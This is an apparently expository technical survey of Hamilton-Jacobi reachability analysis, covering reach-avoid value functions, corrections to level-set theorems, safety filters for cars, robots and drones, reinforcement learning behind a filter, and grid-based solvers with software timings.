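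### From landing windows to moving targets

Earlier methods for adding a failure set to a target problem used a pair of coupled inequalities, or one equation with a side constraint. Their Hamiltonians could be discontinuous, which made the problems hard to solve numerically. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games* (2009), Margellos and Lygeros found formulations in which both the value and the Hamiltonian are continuous, so existing software could solve them.

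If the system must reach the target at the final time, the value function satisfies the avoidance equation with a different starting condition, $V(x,0) = \min\{\ell, g\}$. If it can reach the target at any time, the controller gets the freezing input of Mitchell and colleagues, which lets it hold the system in the target until the final time. The equation therefore has $\max\{0, H\}$ in place of $H$, whereas the avoidance proof used $\min\{0, H\}$.

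Their application needed both versions. European researchers had proposed that each aircraft should pass through a "target window", a region of airspace with an opening and a closing time, to make arrivals more punctual. Margellos and Lygeros worked backwards in two stages:

1. They computed the states at the opening time from which the aircraft could enter the window at some moment before it closed.
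2. They computed the earlier states from which it could be in that first set exactly when the window opened.

The aircraft could vary its airspeed by 10% around the nominal value, against wind of up to 12 m/s. In the simulation, two aircraft on crossing routes entered the same sector 30 seconds apart, and each had to stay outside a cylinder with a radius of five nautical miles around the other. The resulting sets excluded the conflict zone and the states that would inevitably lead into it. To avoid a four-dimensional grid, the method ran a pair of two-dimensional computations side by side and compared them at every step. The sets are therefore a centralised solution, which means that some combination of actions by both aircraft works, but the aircraft have to cooperate.

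The freezing input doesn't work directly for a moving target, because the target would leave while the system stood still. One remedy is to add time to the state, so that freezing also stops the clock, but each extra state variable multiplies the computation needed on a grid. The double-obstacle equation of Fisac and colleagues doesn't need this extra variable. It compares the value with $g$ and $\ell$ at every instant, so both functions, and the dynamics, may change with time. A solver takes an ordinary step backwards in time, raises the value to $g$ wherever it is lower, and then reduces it to $\ell$ wherever it is higher. Including a failure set in the problem adds only this last operation.

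They tested this on a vehicle with a top speed of 0.5 that had to meet a square target moving down the plane at 1.5 while avoiding a smaller square moving down at 1. The vehicle can't outrun the obstacle, so it has to move sideways out of its path. It can't escape if it starts in a triangular region beneath the obstacle, which is about 0.17 units deep for an obstacle 0.2 wide. They also derived the boundary of the reach-avoid set by hand. On grids of 51 to 301 points per side, the computed boundary was off by about a tenth of the grid spacing on average and about half of it at worst. In a second test, a pursuit game with three state variables, the method's result matched that of the method that adds time to the state to within one grid cell, and took much less computation.

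### What the sign of the value proves

A level set theorem relates the sign of $V$ to which player wins. Most of the theorem follows directly from the definition of $V$. If the value at a state is 2, then for every disturbance strategy, some control signal achieves a score of at least 1.99, so the controller wins. If the value is -2, the disturbance has a strategy that keeps every score below -1.99, so the controller loses. Neither conclusion requires conditions on the shape of the sets or on the disturbance.

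The difficult case is a value of exactly zero. The value is the limit of how low the disturbance can hold the controller's score, and the disturbance may not be able to reach that limit. It may have strategies that hold the score to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 but none that holds it to zero. The theorem of Mitchell and colleagues counted every state with value zero as unsafe, but Hirsch and colleagues published a counterexample in July 2026.

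It has two state variables:

$$x_1' = u + d, \qquad x_2' = 1.$$

As an example, a river carries a boat downstream at 1 m/s towards a thin post at the origin. The boat's position is $x_1$ across the river and $x_2$ along it. The pilot can steer sideways at any velocity $u$ between -1 and 1. The wind also pushes the boat sideways, with $d$ always either -1 or 1. The boat fails if it touches the post. It starts ten metres directly upstream of the post, and the time horizon is ten seconds.

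The Hamiltonian is

$$H = \max_u \min_d \left[(u+d)V_1 + V_2\right] = |V_1| - |V_1| + V_2 = V_2,$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the slopes of the value across and along the river. Pilot and wind cancel out, the value at the starting point is zero, and the 2005 theorem concludes that the wind can force a collision.

It can't. The wind has to commit to a strategy first, so the pilot can work out how the wind would push if the boat didn't steer. The wind would always push at full strength one way or the other, so the boat couldn't stay on the centre line for the whole ten seconds. At some moment it would be off to one side, say a millimetre to the right. The pilot keeps the rudder straight until that moment, and because the wind can't respond to later steering in advance, the boat does end up a millimetre to the right. The pilot then steers right at full speed. Even a constant push to the left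 can only cancel this, so the boat passes the post with at least a millimetre to spare.

The value is still zero because the wind can make the miss arbitrarily small. If the wind is adjusted every hundredth of a second, according to the boat's position, to push it back towards the centre line, the boat never strays more than two centimetres from that line. More frequent adjustments make the miss smaller but never eliminate it.

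If the wind could also take every value between -1 and 1, it could respond to each $u$ with $d = -u$, which would keep the boat on the centre line until it hit the post. The Hamiltonian would be the same, because the minimum over $d$ is at an end of the range in either case. The two games therefore have the same equation, although they have different winners from this starting point.

The convexity condition missing from the 2005 theorem rules out such gaps. For each state and control, the velocities that the disturbance can produce must form a convex set, one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. Hirsch and colleagues prove that the disturbance then has a strategy that attains the limit. The condition holds when the disturbance enters the dynamics linearly and its range is convex. It could fail when the disturbance comes from a valve that is either fully open or fully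 shut.

### Open targets and closed obstacles

The second correction concerns whether the sets include their boundaries (closed) or not (open). Fisac and colleagues had assumed a closed target and counted a value of exactly zero as success for the controller. Hirsch and colleagues show that this fails even with a convex disturbance.

Suppose the wind on the same river can use the whole range from -1 to 1, and the pilot now wants to touch the post. The value upstream of the post is again zero. The wind can keep the boat from touching it by pushing at full strength, for the rest of the run, in whichever direction the boat moves in the first instant, or to the right if the boat doesn't move. The pilot can at best cancel this push, so the boat never gets back to the centre line. If the pilot steers right for a hundredth of a second and then left, the boat can pass within two centimetres of the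 post. Steering right for less time brings it closer still, but no steering makes it touch the post.

Targets should therefore be open and obstacles closed, so that the controller wins exactly when the value is above zero. The asymmetry comes from the disturbance's information advantage. Margellos and Lygeros gave that advantage to the controller instead, so their choice of a closed target and an open avoid set suits their game.

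Hirsch and colleagues write that these issues "should not be of immediate concern to the practitioner". That seems right, because both counterexamples concern only states on the zero level set. If the boat that must avoid the post starts one centimetre off the centre line, its value is positive and the pilot wins under either version of the wind. The numerical error in a computed value is much larger than the difference between touching the post and barely missing it, so a careful engineer already treats states near the boundary as unsafe. The correction matters more for a formal proof that relies on every state with value zero belonging to one side.

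### One task that contains the others

None of the five standard tasks includes all the rest. The August 2026 paper of Hirsch and colleagues introduces one that does, the generalised reach-avoid task. The controller can succeed in two ways: by reaching the target before the final time, or by being in a terminal set at the final time. Either way, it must avoid failure until it succeeds. The equation is the double-obstacle equation above, and only the condition at time zero changes:

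$$V(x,0) = \min\{\ell(x),\ \max\{g(x), k(x)\}\}.$$

When a task can succeed in either of two ways, computing a value for each and taking the larger can give the wrong answer. In one counterexample, a point moves along a line with $x' = u + d$, where the control $u$ is between 0 and 1 and the disturbance $d$ is between -1 and 1. The point starts at -2 and has four seconds. It succeeds if it ever enters the interval from -1 to 1, or if it is below 1 at the end. The disturbance can prevent the first by always pushing left and the second by always pushing right. It can't prevent both, because the point has to cross the interval to end at or above 1. Both separate values are negative, so the larger one is too, even though the controller always wins the combined task.

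The same thing happens in a less artificial example, in which a drone over water meets gusts of up to twice its top speed. It must either stay within 9 metres of an antenna for ten seconds or reach a landing pad before losing contact. From some positions, the drone can guarantee that it will do one or the other, but cannot guarantee which.

The terminal set also lets an engineer chain tasks by using the value of a later task as the function $k$ for an earlier one, much as the first stage of the aircraft computation supplied the goal for the second. In one example, either a fast warehouse robot must reach a shelf within 60 seconds or a slow one must reach it within 40. Hirsch and colleagues first solve the last 20 seconds, when only the fast robot can still meet the requirement, and use the result as $k$ for the first 40. In the run they show, the slow robot can't arrive in time and is blocking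 the fast one, so the computed strategy moves the slow robot out of the way. They use the same chaining for a drug infusion that switches on and off every two hours, solving the equation separately for each period.

The generalised task does not reduce the computation needed to find a value function for a system with many state variables. The paper also covers only finite horizons, whereas methods that learn reach-avoid values from data usually assume an infinite horizon and add a discount factor.

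## Turning the value function into a safety filter

The sign of the value shows whether a state is safe, and the gradient shows which control is best there. A safety filter uses both. It receives the action $u_{\text{nom}}$ that the nominal controller proposes and applies

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{nom}} & \text{if } V(x) > \varepsilon, \\ \arg\max_u \min_d \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d) & \text{if } V(x) \le \varepsilon. \end{cases}$$

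The threshold $\varepsilon$ is zero or a small positive number. The second line is the safe control, which raises the value as fast as possible (or lowers it as slowly as possible) against the worst disturbance. For the car moving towards the wall, this control is full braking. $V$ is the infinite-horizon value, so the filter does not depend on time.

### Why the system stays safe

Both terms of the stationary equation, including $\max_u \min_d \nabla V \cdot f$, are at least zero. Therefore, wherever the gradient exists, the safe control keeps the value from falling, whatever the disturbance does.

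If the value starts above $\varepsilon$, the filter keeps it at $\varepsilon$ or above. The value changes continuously, so before dropping below $\varepsilon$ it would have to equal $\varepsilon$ at some last moment. From that moment on the filter would apply the safe control, under which the value can't fall. The margin also stays at $\varepsilon$ or above, because the value never exceeds the margin. This argument holds for any nominal controller, including a partly trained network or one that chooses controls at random.

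Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, reach the same guarantee through Nagumo's 1942 theorem, which states that a system stays inside a set with a smooth boundary exactly when its velocity never points outwards at that boundary. They also note that the switching rule could in principle switch infinitely often within a finite time. Holding the safe control for a short interval each time it takes over prevents this.

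Kinks in the value function cause a different problem, because the second line of the rule needs a gradient and there is none at a kink. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) tests two remedies on a robot driving straight at an obstacle, where the value function has the same kind of kink as it does for the car facing a pillar. Using the gradient from either side of the kink produced a safe turn. So did a smooth neural approximation of the value function, which in this example marked slightly more states as unsafe than the grid solution did.

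With $\varepsilon = 0$, the rule is the least-restrictive filter. The disturbance can force failure from any state with a negative value, so every filter that guarantees safety against the same disturbances must keep the system out of those states. The least-restrictive filter intervenes only at their boundary, and no filter with the same guarantee can let the nominal controller act unchanged in more states. It is least restrictive only in where it intervenes, because at the boundary the rule imposes one particular action even if several others would also be safe.

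### What sampling does to the guarantee

The proof assumes that the filter checks the state continuously, but a digital controller reads the state, chooses an action and holds it until the next reading, for example a tenth of a second later.

When the car is 17 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s, its value is $17 - 100/6 = 0.33$, so a filter with a threshold of zero passes the learner's action. The learner accelerates fully, and the worst disturbance adds another 1 m/s². After 0.1 seconds the car is 15.98 metres from the wall at 10.5 m/s, and the value has fallen to -2.4. The filter now brakes as hard as it can, but under the same disturbance the car hits the wall at 3.8 m/s.

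The threshold therefore has to cover the largest drop in one step, which here is about 2.7 metres. For a step of $h$ seconds, the drop under full acceleration is

$$\tfrac{8}{3}vh + \tfrac{20}{3}h^2.$$

The value can drop by 8.1 metres between checks at 30 m/s but by only 0.6 metres at 2 m/s, so a single threshold large enough for a motorway is far too cautious for a car park. Checking a hundred times a second reduces the drop at 10 m/s to 0.27 metres. The car needs no extra allowance for full braking, because holding the brakes on for a whole step loses no value even in the worst case. A machine whose best evasive action changes within a step would lose some value and need an allowance for it.

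A filter can also check the action instead of the state. It predicts the worst value at the next reading and passes the action if that value is still positive. At 17 metres and 10 m/s, this filter would reject full acceleration but accept braking at 3 m/s², which leaves a value just above zero. A filter using the 2.7-metre threshold would override both actions.

Borquez and colleagues simulated a blimp flying among spherical obstacles. With a threshold of zero, the least-restrictive filter let the blimp slightly enter the obstacles because of the finite time step and the grid's limited resolution. For a wheeled robot, they raised the threshold to 0.05, and the robot avoided the obstacles.

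### Abrupt switching and smoother filters

Suppose the learner always wants to accelerate, the road is level and calm, and the threshold is 2.8 metres. At 10 m/s, one step of full acceleration uses up about 2.4 metres of value, while one step of full braking regains about 0.3. The car therefore accelerates fully for a tenth of a second, brakes fully for about nine tenths, and then accelerates again. This switching, called chattering, wears out actuators, wastes energy, and would be very uncomfortable for passengers.

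Part of the remedy is to use more of the available actions. Borquez and colleagues characterise the set of all safe controls at a state:

$$U_{\text{safe}}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{every allowed control} & \text{if } V(x) > 0, \\ \{u : \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d^*) = 0\} & \text{if } V(x) = 0, \\ \text{no control} & \text{if } V(x) < 0. \end{cases}$$

Here $d^*$ is the worst disturbance. Inside the safe set, any control is safe for a short enough time. On the boundary, the safe controls are those that hold the value at zero. The smooth least-restrictive filter applies the safe control closest to the proposed control $u_{\text{nom}}$, which it finds by minimising $\|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2$ over the safe controls. When the inputs enter the dynamics linearly, the condition on $u$ is linear and the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve at every step.

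A machine with several inputs often has many safe controls on the boundary, and one of them may be close to the nominal controller's output. The car has only one safe control there, because against the worst disturbance the value function changes at the rate $-\tfrac{v}{3}(u+4)$, which is zero only at $u = -4$. The smooth filter therefore brakes just as abruptly as the original.

The blending filter starts earlier. At every state it solves the same kind of program with the constraint

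$$\nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d^*) \ge -\alpha V(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive rate that the designer picks. The value may fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. For the car, the constraint becomes $u \le -4 + 3\alpha V/v$. These are the resulting limits at 10 m/s:

| Value (m) | Largest acceleration at $\alpha = 1$ (m/s²) | Largest acceleration at $\alpha = 4$ (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 4 (no restriction) |
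| 10 | -1 | 4 (no restriction) |
| 5 | -2.5 | 2 |
| 0 | -4 | -4 |

The program always has a solution when the state is inside the safe set, because the safe control keeps the value from falling and so satisfies the constraint for any allowed rate of decrease.

A low rate makes the filter cautious. The blimp took a long, winding route to its goal at $\alpha = 0.75$ and flew much closer to the obstacles at $\alpha = 4$, but it didn't touch them in either case. Borquez and colleagues recommend the blending filter with a high rate. They also build a liveness filter, which keeps a system inside the set of states from which it can still reach its target in time. In a simulated rocket landing with this filter, the total cost fell as the rate rose to about 1, then slowly increased because the rocket made its corrections too late.

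The constraint comes from control barrier functions, a separate approach to safe control. Such a function, $h(x)$, is positive inside a chosen safe set, and some allowed control always keeps its rate of change at or above $-\alpha h$. Engineers usually design one by hand, and the result may be too cautious or require more braking than the machine has. Tonkens and Herbert (2022), in *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, use reachability to repair these hand-designed candidates. They use the control barrier-value function of Choi and colleagues, which multiplies each future margin by a factor $e^{\alpha(s-t)}$ that grows with time. The factor is positive, so it doesn't change the sign of the value or the safe set, and at $\alpha = 0$ the function is the ordinary safety value. A function computed with one rate also works in a filter with any higher rate,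 so an engineer can compute the safety value once and tune $\alpha$ afterwards. Tonkens and Herbert's algorithm starts the reachability computation from the hand-designed candidate, and no update makes the candidate less safe.

A high rate needs fast sampling. Suppose the car has a value of 1 metre at 10 m/s and the rate is 20 per second. The constraint then allows an acceleration of 2 m/s², and holding it for 0.1 seconds against the worst disturbance takes the value to about -1 metre. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) warns that satisfying the barrier condition only at the sampling times does not guarantee safety. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) gives a margin, proportional to the sampling period, that also covers the time between samples.

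### Putting the safety value into the plan

All these filters correct the current action without accounting for where the correction leads. Wabersich and colleagues measured the effect of this on an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on a motor. The nominal signal applies full torque for six seconds, first in one direction and then in the other, and the filters intervene repeatedly. An ideal filter, given the whole signal in advance, overrides it only for about the first two seconds, which leaves the pendulum in a position from which it can follow the rest unaltered. Real filters don't have this information, but a planner can at least take the safety value into account when choosing the path.

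Model predictive control plans a short sequence of actions, executes the first few and then plans again. A collision-free plan can still end in a state from which a collision is unavoidable. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) constrains the last state of every plan to have a safety value of at least $\varepsilon$.

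If the value function and the model are exact and the system starts in the safe set, a safe plan always exists. After the robot executes the first few actions, the rest of the old plan still leads to a state in the safe set. Some control keeps the system safe forever from that state, so the planner can add it to the end of the old plan. This holds however short the plan is.

They tested the method on a simulated robot arm with 14 state variables and weakened motors, which had to carry a heavy load past a cylinder. A neural network supplied the safety value. They compared the method with the same planner without the new constraint, both alone and followed by a blending filter. Each method ran from 100 random starting states at each of five plan lengths, with steps of 0.04 seconds. The table gives the share of runs without a collision.

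| Steps in the plan | Planner alone | Planner and filter | Safety value in the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 | 70% | 83% | 81% |
| 10 | 81% | 88% | 84% |
| 12 | 83% | 90% | 84% |
| 15 | 84% | 82% | 88% |

The new constraint helps a great deal when plans are short, but so does the filter, which avoided collisions in 423 of its 500 runs against 417 for the new method. The gains in simulation lie elsewhere. With eight-step plans, the arm kept an average of 19 centimetres from the cylinder, compared with 17 with the filter, and the solver needed about half as many iterations. Each plan took longer, 29 milliseconds instead of 21, because every iteration has to evaluate the network and its gradient. (These averages include only collision-free runs, which differ between methods.)

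Most of the failures came from the solver. In 72 of the 83 runs that ended in a collision, the solver had already failed to satisfy the new constraint while the arm was still in the learned safe set. Raising $\varepsilon$ to allow for errors in the network can make this worse, since a tighter constraint is harder to satisfy.

On a real arm, the method avoided a virtual obstacle in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 4 for the filter and 3 for the planner alone. This is the best evidence here for planning over filtering, but with ten trials per method, the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

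Some planners simulate many random action sequences and combine the best. *DualGuard MPPI* (2025) applies a least-restrictive filter inside every simulated run, so that no run is wasted on a crash, and then filters the final plan as well. *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* (2026) points out that this approach is limited because engineers can often compute a complex machine's value function only for a simplified model, and the resulting safe set may be wrong for the real machine.

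### Training a learner behind a filter

A policy trained with the filter on can also learn to account for it. The interpretation of the training data then depends on whether they record the action the policy proposed or the one the filter applied. For example, if the policy proposes 4 m/s² at the edge of the safe set and the filter applies -4 m/s² instead, the data can pair the car's slowing down with either action.

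In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) explain that whether to store the proposed action or the executed one depends on the learning algorithm. On-policy algorithms learn only from the current policy's choices, so they have to store the proposed action. *FAITH* (2026) trains its task policy with an on-policy algorithm, so it uses the probabilities of the proposed actions with the rewards of the filtered run. Off-policy algorithms can learn from any controller's data, so they can store either action. Storing the executed action treats the filter as an expert to imitate.

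*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the critic should learn from the executed action, since otherwise it credits outcomes to actions that the machine never took. That is right if the critic is supposed to describe the car. If the filter counts as part of the environment, the critic can consistently learn from the proposed action instead, because proposing 4 m/s² at the edge does slow the car down. Mixing the two approaches is an error. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores both actions, trains the critic on the executed one, and also filters the next action when it computes the critic's learning target.

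In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) treat the filter as part of the environment. They define a perfect filter as one that passes every action that keeps the next state in the maximal safe set and replaces every other action with a safe one. They prove that the best policy trained behind such a filter, and deployed with the same filter, achieves as much reward as the best safe policy. The filter never alters a safe policy, so every safe policy is still available to the learner. The executed behaviour is always safe, so it can't achieve more reward than the best safe policy. In tests on the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, they recorded no violations during training, and the final performance matched or exceeded that of learners without a filter.

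The theorem covers the best result that training can reach, but not how quickly a learner reaches it. It also requires the filter to allow *every* safe action. The car's threshold of 2.7 metres doesn't meet this requirement because it blocks braking at 3 m/s², which is safe. A learner using that filter may end up with a lower return than the best safe policy.

Adding the filter only after training is simpler, but the policy is then not trained to handle the filter's corrections. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew a small drone this way, it tracked its reference path poorly. With a policy trained with the filter, the drone flew more smoothly and tracked the path better. Their filter checks safety by planning ahead, without a precomputed value function, but the same training changes apply to other filters.

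A drawback of the least-restrictive filter is that the learner can come to rely on it. At the edge of the safe set, the filter brakes the car whatever the policy proposes, so every proposal earns the same reward and the policy isn't trained to brake. It may keep proposing full acceleration up to the wall. This does no harm while the filter works, but the car will crash if someone switches the filter off.

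A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter corrects an action. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results with a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction. The penalty encourages the policy to brake on its own, but too large a weight distorts the task, and no weight guarantees that the trained policy will propose only safe actions. *FAITH* omits the penalty so that safety never competes with the task in the policy's objective, and it keeps the filter on after training.

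## Solving the equation on a grid

The car's value function has a formula, but very few other systems have a value function that does. For the rest, a level-set solver computes an approximation. It stores $V$ as a table of numbers, one for each node of a regular grid over the state variables. The table starts at $V = \ell$, and the solver steps backwards in time until the numbers stop changing. For the car, the grid could cover distances from 0 to 40 metres and speeds from 0 to 20 m/s, with 101 nodes along each axis, spaced 0.4 metres and 0.2 m/s apart.

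### One step of the solver

Where the value is below the margin, the equation reduces to $\partial V/\partial t = -H$, so a step of $\Delta t$ back in time adds about $H\,\Delta t$ to the value. Initially $V = p$, so at the node for 20 metres and 12 m/s, the slope is 1 along distance and 0 along speed, and the Hamiltonian $-vV_p + 3|V_v|$ is -12. A step of 0.01 seconds lowers the value from 20 to 19.88. The table now holds $p - 0.01v$, so the slope along speed is -0.01 and the Hamiltonian is -11.97. The second step gives 19.7603, against an exact value of 19.7606. After about 400 steps, the braking term cancels the closing speed, and the value settles near -4.

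**Slopes.** The solver has only the table, so it must estimate the slopes from neighbouring nodes. It makes two estimates for each state variable, one mainly from the nodes to the left ($D^-$) and one mainly from those to the right ($D^+$). The simplest estimate is the difference from the adjacent node divided by the spacing. Most solvers also offer the more accurate weighted essentially non-oscillatory (WENO) scheme. For each one-sided slope, it fits three curves to overlapping groups of nodes and averages their slopes, giving more weight to smoother curves. Where $V$ is smooth, the average is accurate to fifth order, so halving the spacing divides the error by about 32. Near a kink, any curve that crosses the kink is rough and gets almost no weight, so the estimate comes almost entirely from nodes on one side of the kink.

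**The Hamiltonian.** At a kink the two slopes disagree, and the solver has to combine them. The Lax-Friedrichs method uses

$$\hat H = H\!\left(x,\ \frac{D^- + D^+}{2}\right) + \sum_i \alpha_i\, \frac{D_i^+ - D_i^-}{2},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the fastest rate at which $H$ can change with the $i$-th slope. For the car, this is $|v|$ for distance and 3 for speed. The sum is called dissipation because it acts like the spreading of heat, lowering peaks in the value and filling in valleys. Where $V$ is smooth, the two slopes nearly agree and the dissipation almost vanishes.

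The solver needs dissipation to compute the value correctly. Suppose the boat drifting at up to 1 m/s on the canal is midway between two rocks six metres apart. The margin, now the distance to the nearer rock, is $3 - |x|$. The value at the midpoint should fall by 1 every second, reaching zero after three seconds. But the slopes on either side of the midpoint are 1 and -1, so their average is zero, and so is the Hamiltonian $-|V_x|$. Without dissipation, the solver would leave the value at 3 forever, although the current can push the boat onto a rock. With $\alpha = 1$, the dissipation is $(-1-1)/2 = -1$, and the value falls at the right rate. Dissipation also damps small ripples that would otherwise grow from step to step.

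**The time step.** The new value at a node depends only on nodes nearby. If the system can cross several cells in one step, the values that matter lie outside that neighbourhood and the computation becomes unstable. Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022), in *OptimizedDP*, give the limit as

$$\Delta t \le \left( \sum_i \frac{\alpha_i}{\Delta x_i} \right)^{-1},$$

with the largest $\alpha_i$ found anywhere on the grid. On the car's grid, the sum is $20/0.4 + 3/0.2 = 65$ per second, so a step can last at most 0.015 seconds. Solvers usually stay below the limit, for example by multiplying it by 0.75.

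**The minimum with the margin.** After each step, the solver reduces the value to $\ell$ wherever it has risen above it. The whole procedure, with the simplest time step, is:

```
V ← ℓ at every node
Δt ← 0.75 / (largest value on the grid of Σ αᵢ/Δxᵢ)
repeat
    for every node x
        for every state variable i
            D⁻ᵢ, D⁺ᵢ ← slopes of V from the left and from the right
            Dᵢ ← (D⁻ᵢ + D⁺ᵢ) / 2
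        H ← max over u, min over d, of D · f(x, u, d)
        rate ← H + Σ αᵢ (D⁺ᵢ − D⁻ᵢ) / 2
        V_new(x) ← min( V(x) + Δt · rate, ℓ(x) )
    change ← largest |V_new − V| over all nodes
    V ← V_new
until change < tolerance
```

More accurate solvers replace the single step with a Runge-Kutta scheme, which takes two or three provisional steps and averages them.

Some programs take the minimum with the *previous* value instead of $\ell$, and others forbid a positive Hamiltonian, as in the 2005 theorem. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, point out that the popular library hj_reachability must be configured to do this. Otherwise, the value can grow again after a failure, so the car that passes through the wall and reverses out would count as safe.

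A solver that starts from $\ell$ approaches the solution from above, so if it stops before converging, it marks too many states as safe.

### Checking the solver against a known answer

Mitchell and colleagues tested their solver on a game with an exact solution. Two identical vehicles move in a plane at constant speed, and each controls only its turn rate. The pursuer tries to get within a set distance of the evader, which tries to prevent this. *Reach Sets and the Hamilton-Jacobi Equation* (Mitchell, 2004) describes a version in which the vehicles move at speed 5, turn at a rate of at most 1, and collide if they come within 5 units of each other.

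Only the relative position and heading matter, which leaves three state variables. With the evader at the origin facing along the $x$ axis, the pursuer at $(x,y)$ with relative heading $\psi$ moves according to

$$x' = -5 + 5\cos\psi + uy, \qquad y' = 5\sin\psi - ux, \qquad \psi' = d - u,$$

where $u$ is the evader's turn rate and $d$ the pursuer's. Collecting the terms in $u$ and $d$ gives

$$H = 5(\cos\psi - 1)V_x + 5\sin\psi\,V_y + |yV_x - xV_y - V_\psi| - |V_\psi|.$$

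Antony Merz had solved this game by hand in 1972 with the pursuer at the origin. The game is not symmetric between pursuer and evader, so Mitchell and colleagues reworked his solution to put the evader at the origin and calculated about 240,000 points on the exact boundary of the unsafe set. The solver's boundary differed from the exact one by about one grid cell at worst and by less than 3% of a cell on average. As they refined the grid, the largest error shrank roughly in proportion to the spacing. That is much slower than fifth order, but high-order slope estimates lose their accuracy at kinks.

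They then applied the model to air traffic, where failure means losing the five-mile separation. For each pair of aircraft whose flight paths might conflict, they played the game twice, with each aircraft in turn as the threat. They used reachable tubes computed in advance for a range of speeds and turn rates, and reported a conflict when the recorded positions put one aircraft inside the other's tube. In one case, a flight from Anchorage to Los Angeles entered the tube of a flight arriving in San Francisco from Philadelphia. An air traffic controller had resolved the conflict by ordering the San Francisco flight to descend, an option the flat model doesn't include.

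The study covered about 1,600 cases from the control centre for northern California and Nevada. Mitchell and colleagues report that the method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms, which is surprisingly few for a model that treats every other pilot as an opponent seeking a collision. The evidence that the method misses nothing is weaker, because conflicts are rare. Mitchell's earlier count of one hour's traffic lists 1,590 pairs of aircraft and only 25 detected conflicts. If the later study had about as many conflicts, a method that misses one in ten would still have had about a 7% chance of catching them all.

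### The error can go either way

A safety engineer would like a solver's errors to always make the safe set smaller, but standard level-set solvers don't guarantee this. Mitchell and colleagues state that they aim for the most accurate approximation and that "the error may be of either sign".

Dissipation alone can produce both signs. With the simplest slope estimates, the car's table settles at

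$$p - \frac{v^2}{6} - \frac{v\,\Delta v}{6}$$

instead of $p - v^2/6$. At 12 m/s on the grid above, the computed value is 0.4 metres too low. The solver therefore marks a car 24.2 metres from the wall as unsafe, although it can just stop. This error is harmless, and it arises because the value curves downwards as speed rises, so dissipation lowers it. In front of the pillar in the road, the value has a valley along the centre line. There, dissipation pushes the value up, which can make an unsafe state look safe.

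WENO slopes make these errors much smaller but don't guarantee that they fall on the safe side. Schemes from viability theory, a related approach that works with sets directly, can guarantee this, but they locate the boundary only to the nearest grid cell and give no information about which safe states are close to danger. An engineer who uses a level-set solver can instead raise the filter's threshold $\varepsilon$ to cover the expected error. The two-vehicle game suggests allowing for an error of about one cell, though nobody can measure the error directly in a problem without an exact solution.

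Seemingly minor choices in a solver can move the boundary of the unsafe set more than rounding does. Weekly and Bayen compared their solver with hj_reachability on a pursuit game with four state variables. With default settings, their unsafe set was more than 7% smaller than hj_reachability's. Most of the gap came from the edge of the grid, where the two programs extrapolate differently to fill in missing neighbours. The rest came from a smaller dissipation coefficient. After they matched both choices, the sets agreed to within 0.6%. Switching from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers changed at most 0.1% of the unsafe cells. Agreement between two programs doesn't show that either is right, but the 7% gap is a good reason to keep the unsafe set from reaching the edge of the grid where possible.

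### Memory and time

Each additional state variable multiplies the number of nodes by the number of points along its axis. The table below shows the space needed to store one copy of the grid values, at 100 points per variable and 8 bytes per value. The last column shows how much the work grows if the engineer halves the spacing in every direction.

| State variables | Nodes | One copy of $V$ | Work after halving the spacing |
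|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 80 kB | 8 times |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 8 MB | 16 times |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 0.8 GB | 32 times |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 80 GB | 64 times |
| 6 | 10¹² | 8 TB | 128 times |

This growth is called the curse of dimensionality. Halving the spacing in six dimensions multiplies the number of nodes by 64. The stability limit also halves the time step, so the solver needs twice as many steps. A drone model with 12 state variables would need $8 \times 10^{24}$ bytes of memory, which faster hardware won't make practical.

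Solvers also need memory for intermediate results. Bui and colleagues explain that ToolboxLS, the MATLAB package that grew out of Mitchell's work, stores slopes, dynamics and other temporary quantities in separate full-size arrays. With four state variables, the left and right slopes alone would fill eight more arrays, or 6.4 GB at 100 points per variable. Their program, OptimizedDP, computes each node's new value in one pass without storing these arrays. That let them solve a problem with six state variables, an underwater vehicle tracking a planned path in waves, on a personal computer. They were limited to 25 points per variable, and the run took a day. On the car's grid, 25 points would put the distance nodes 1.7 metres apart.

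### Software

ToolboxLS is the oldest of the common tools, and helperOC is a set of MATLAB functions that makes it easier to use for reachability. BEACLS reimplements both in C++ and supports graphics processors (GPUs). OptimizedDP compiles a problem description written in Python to run on all the cores of an ordinary processor. hj_reachability, a library from Stanford's Autonomous Systems Laboratory, is written in JAX, a Python system for numerical computing that also runs on GPUs.

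| Tool | Language | Hardware in the test | Three state variables | Four state variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolboxLS with helperOC | MATLAB | 16-thread CPU | 3.8 s (100 points each) | 196 s (60 points each) |
| BEACLS | C++, CUDA | 16-thread CPU | 1.5 s (100) | 244 s (60) |
| OptimizedDP | Python, HeteroCL | 16-thread CPU | 0.56 s (100) | 19 s (60) |
| hj_reachability | Python, JAX | Workstation GPU | 0.80 s (101) | 3.9 s (51) |
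| Weekly and Bayen's solver | C++, CUDA | Workstation GPU | 0.10 s (101) | 0.22 s (51) |

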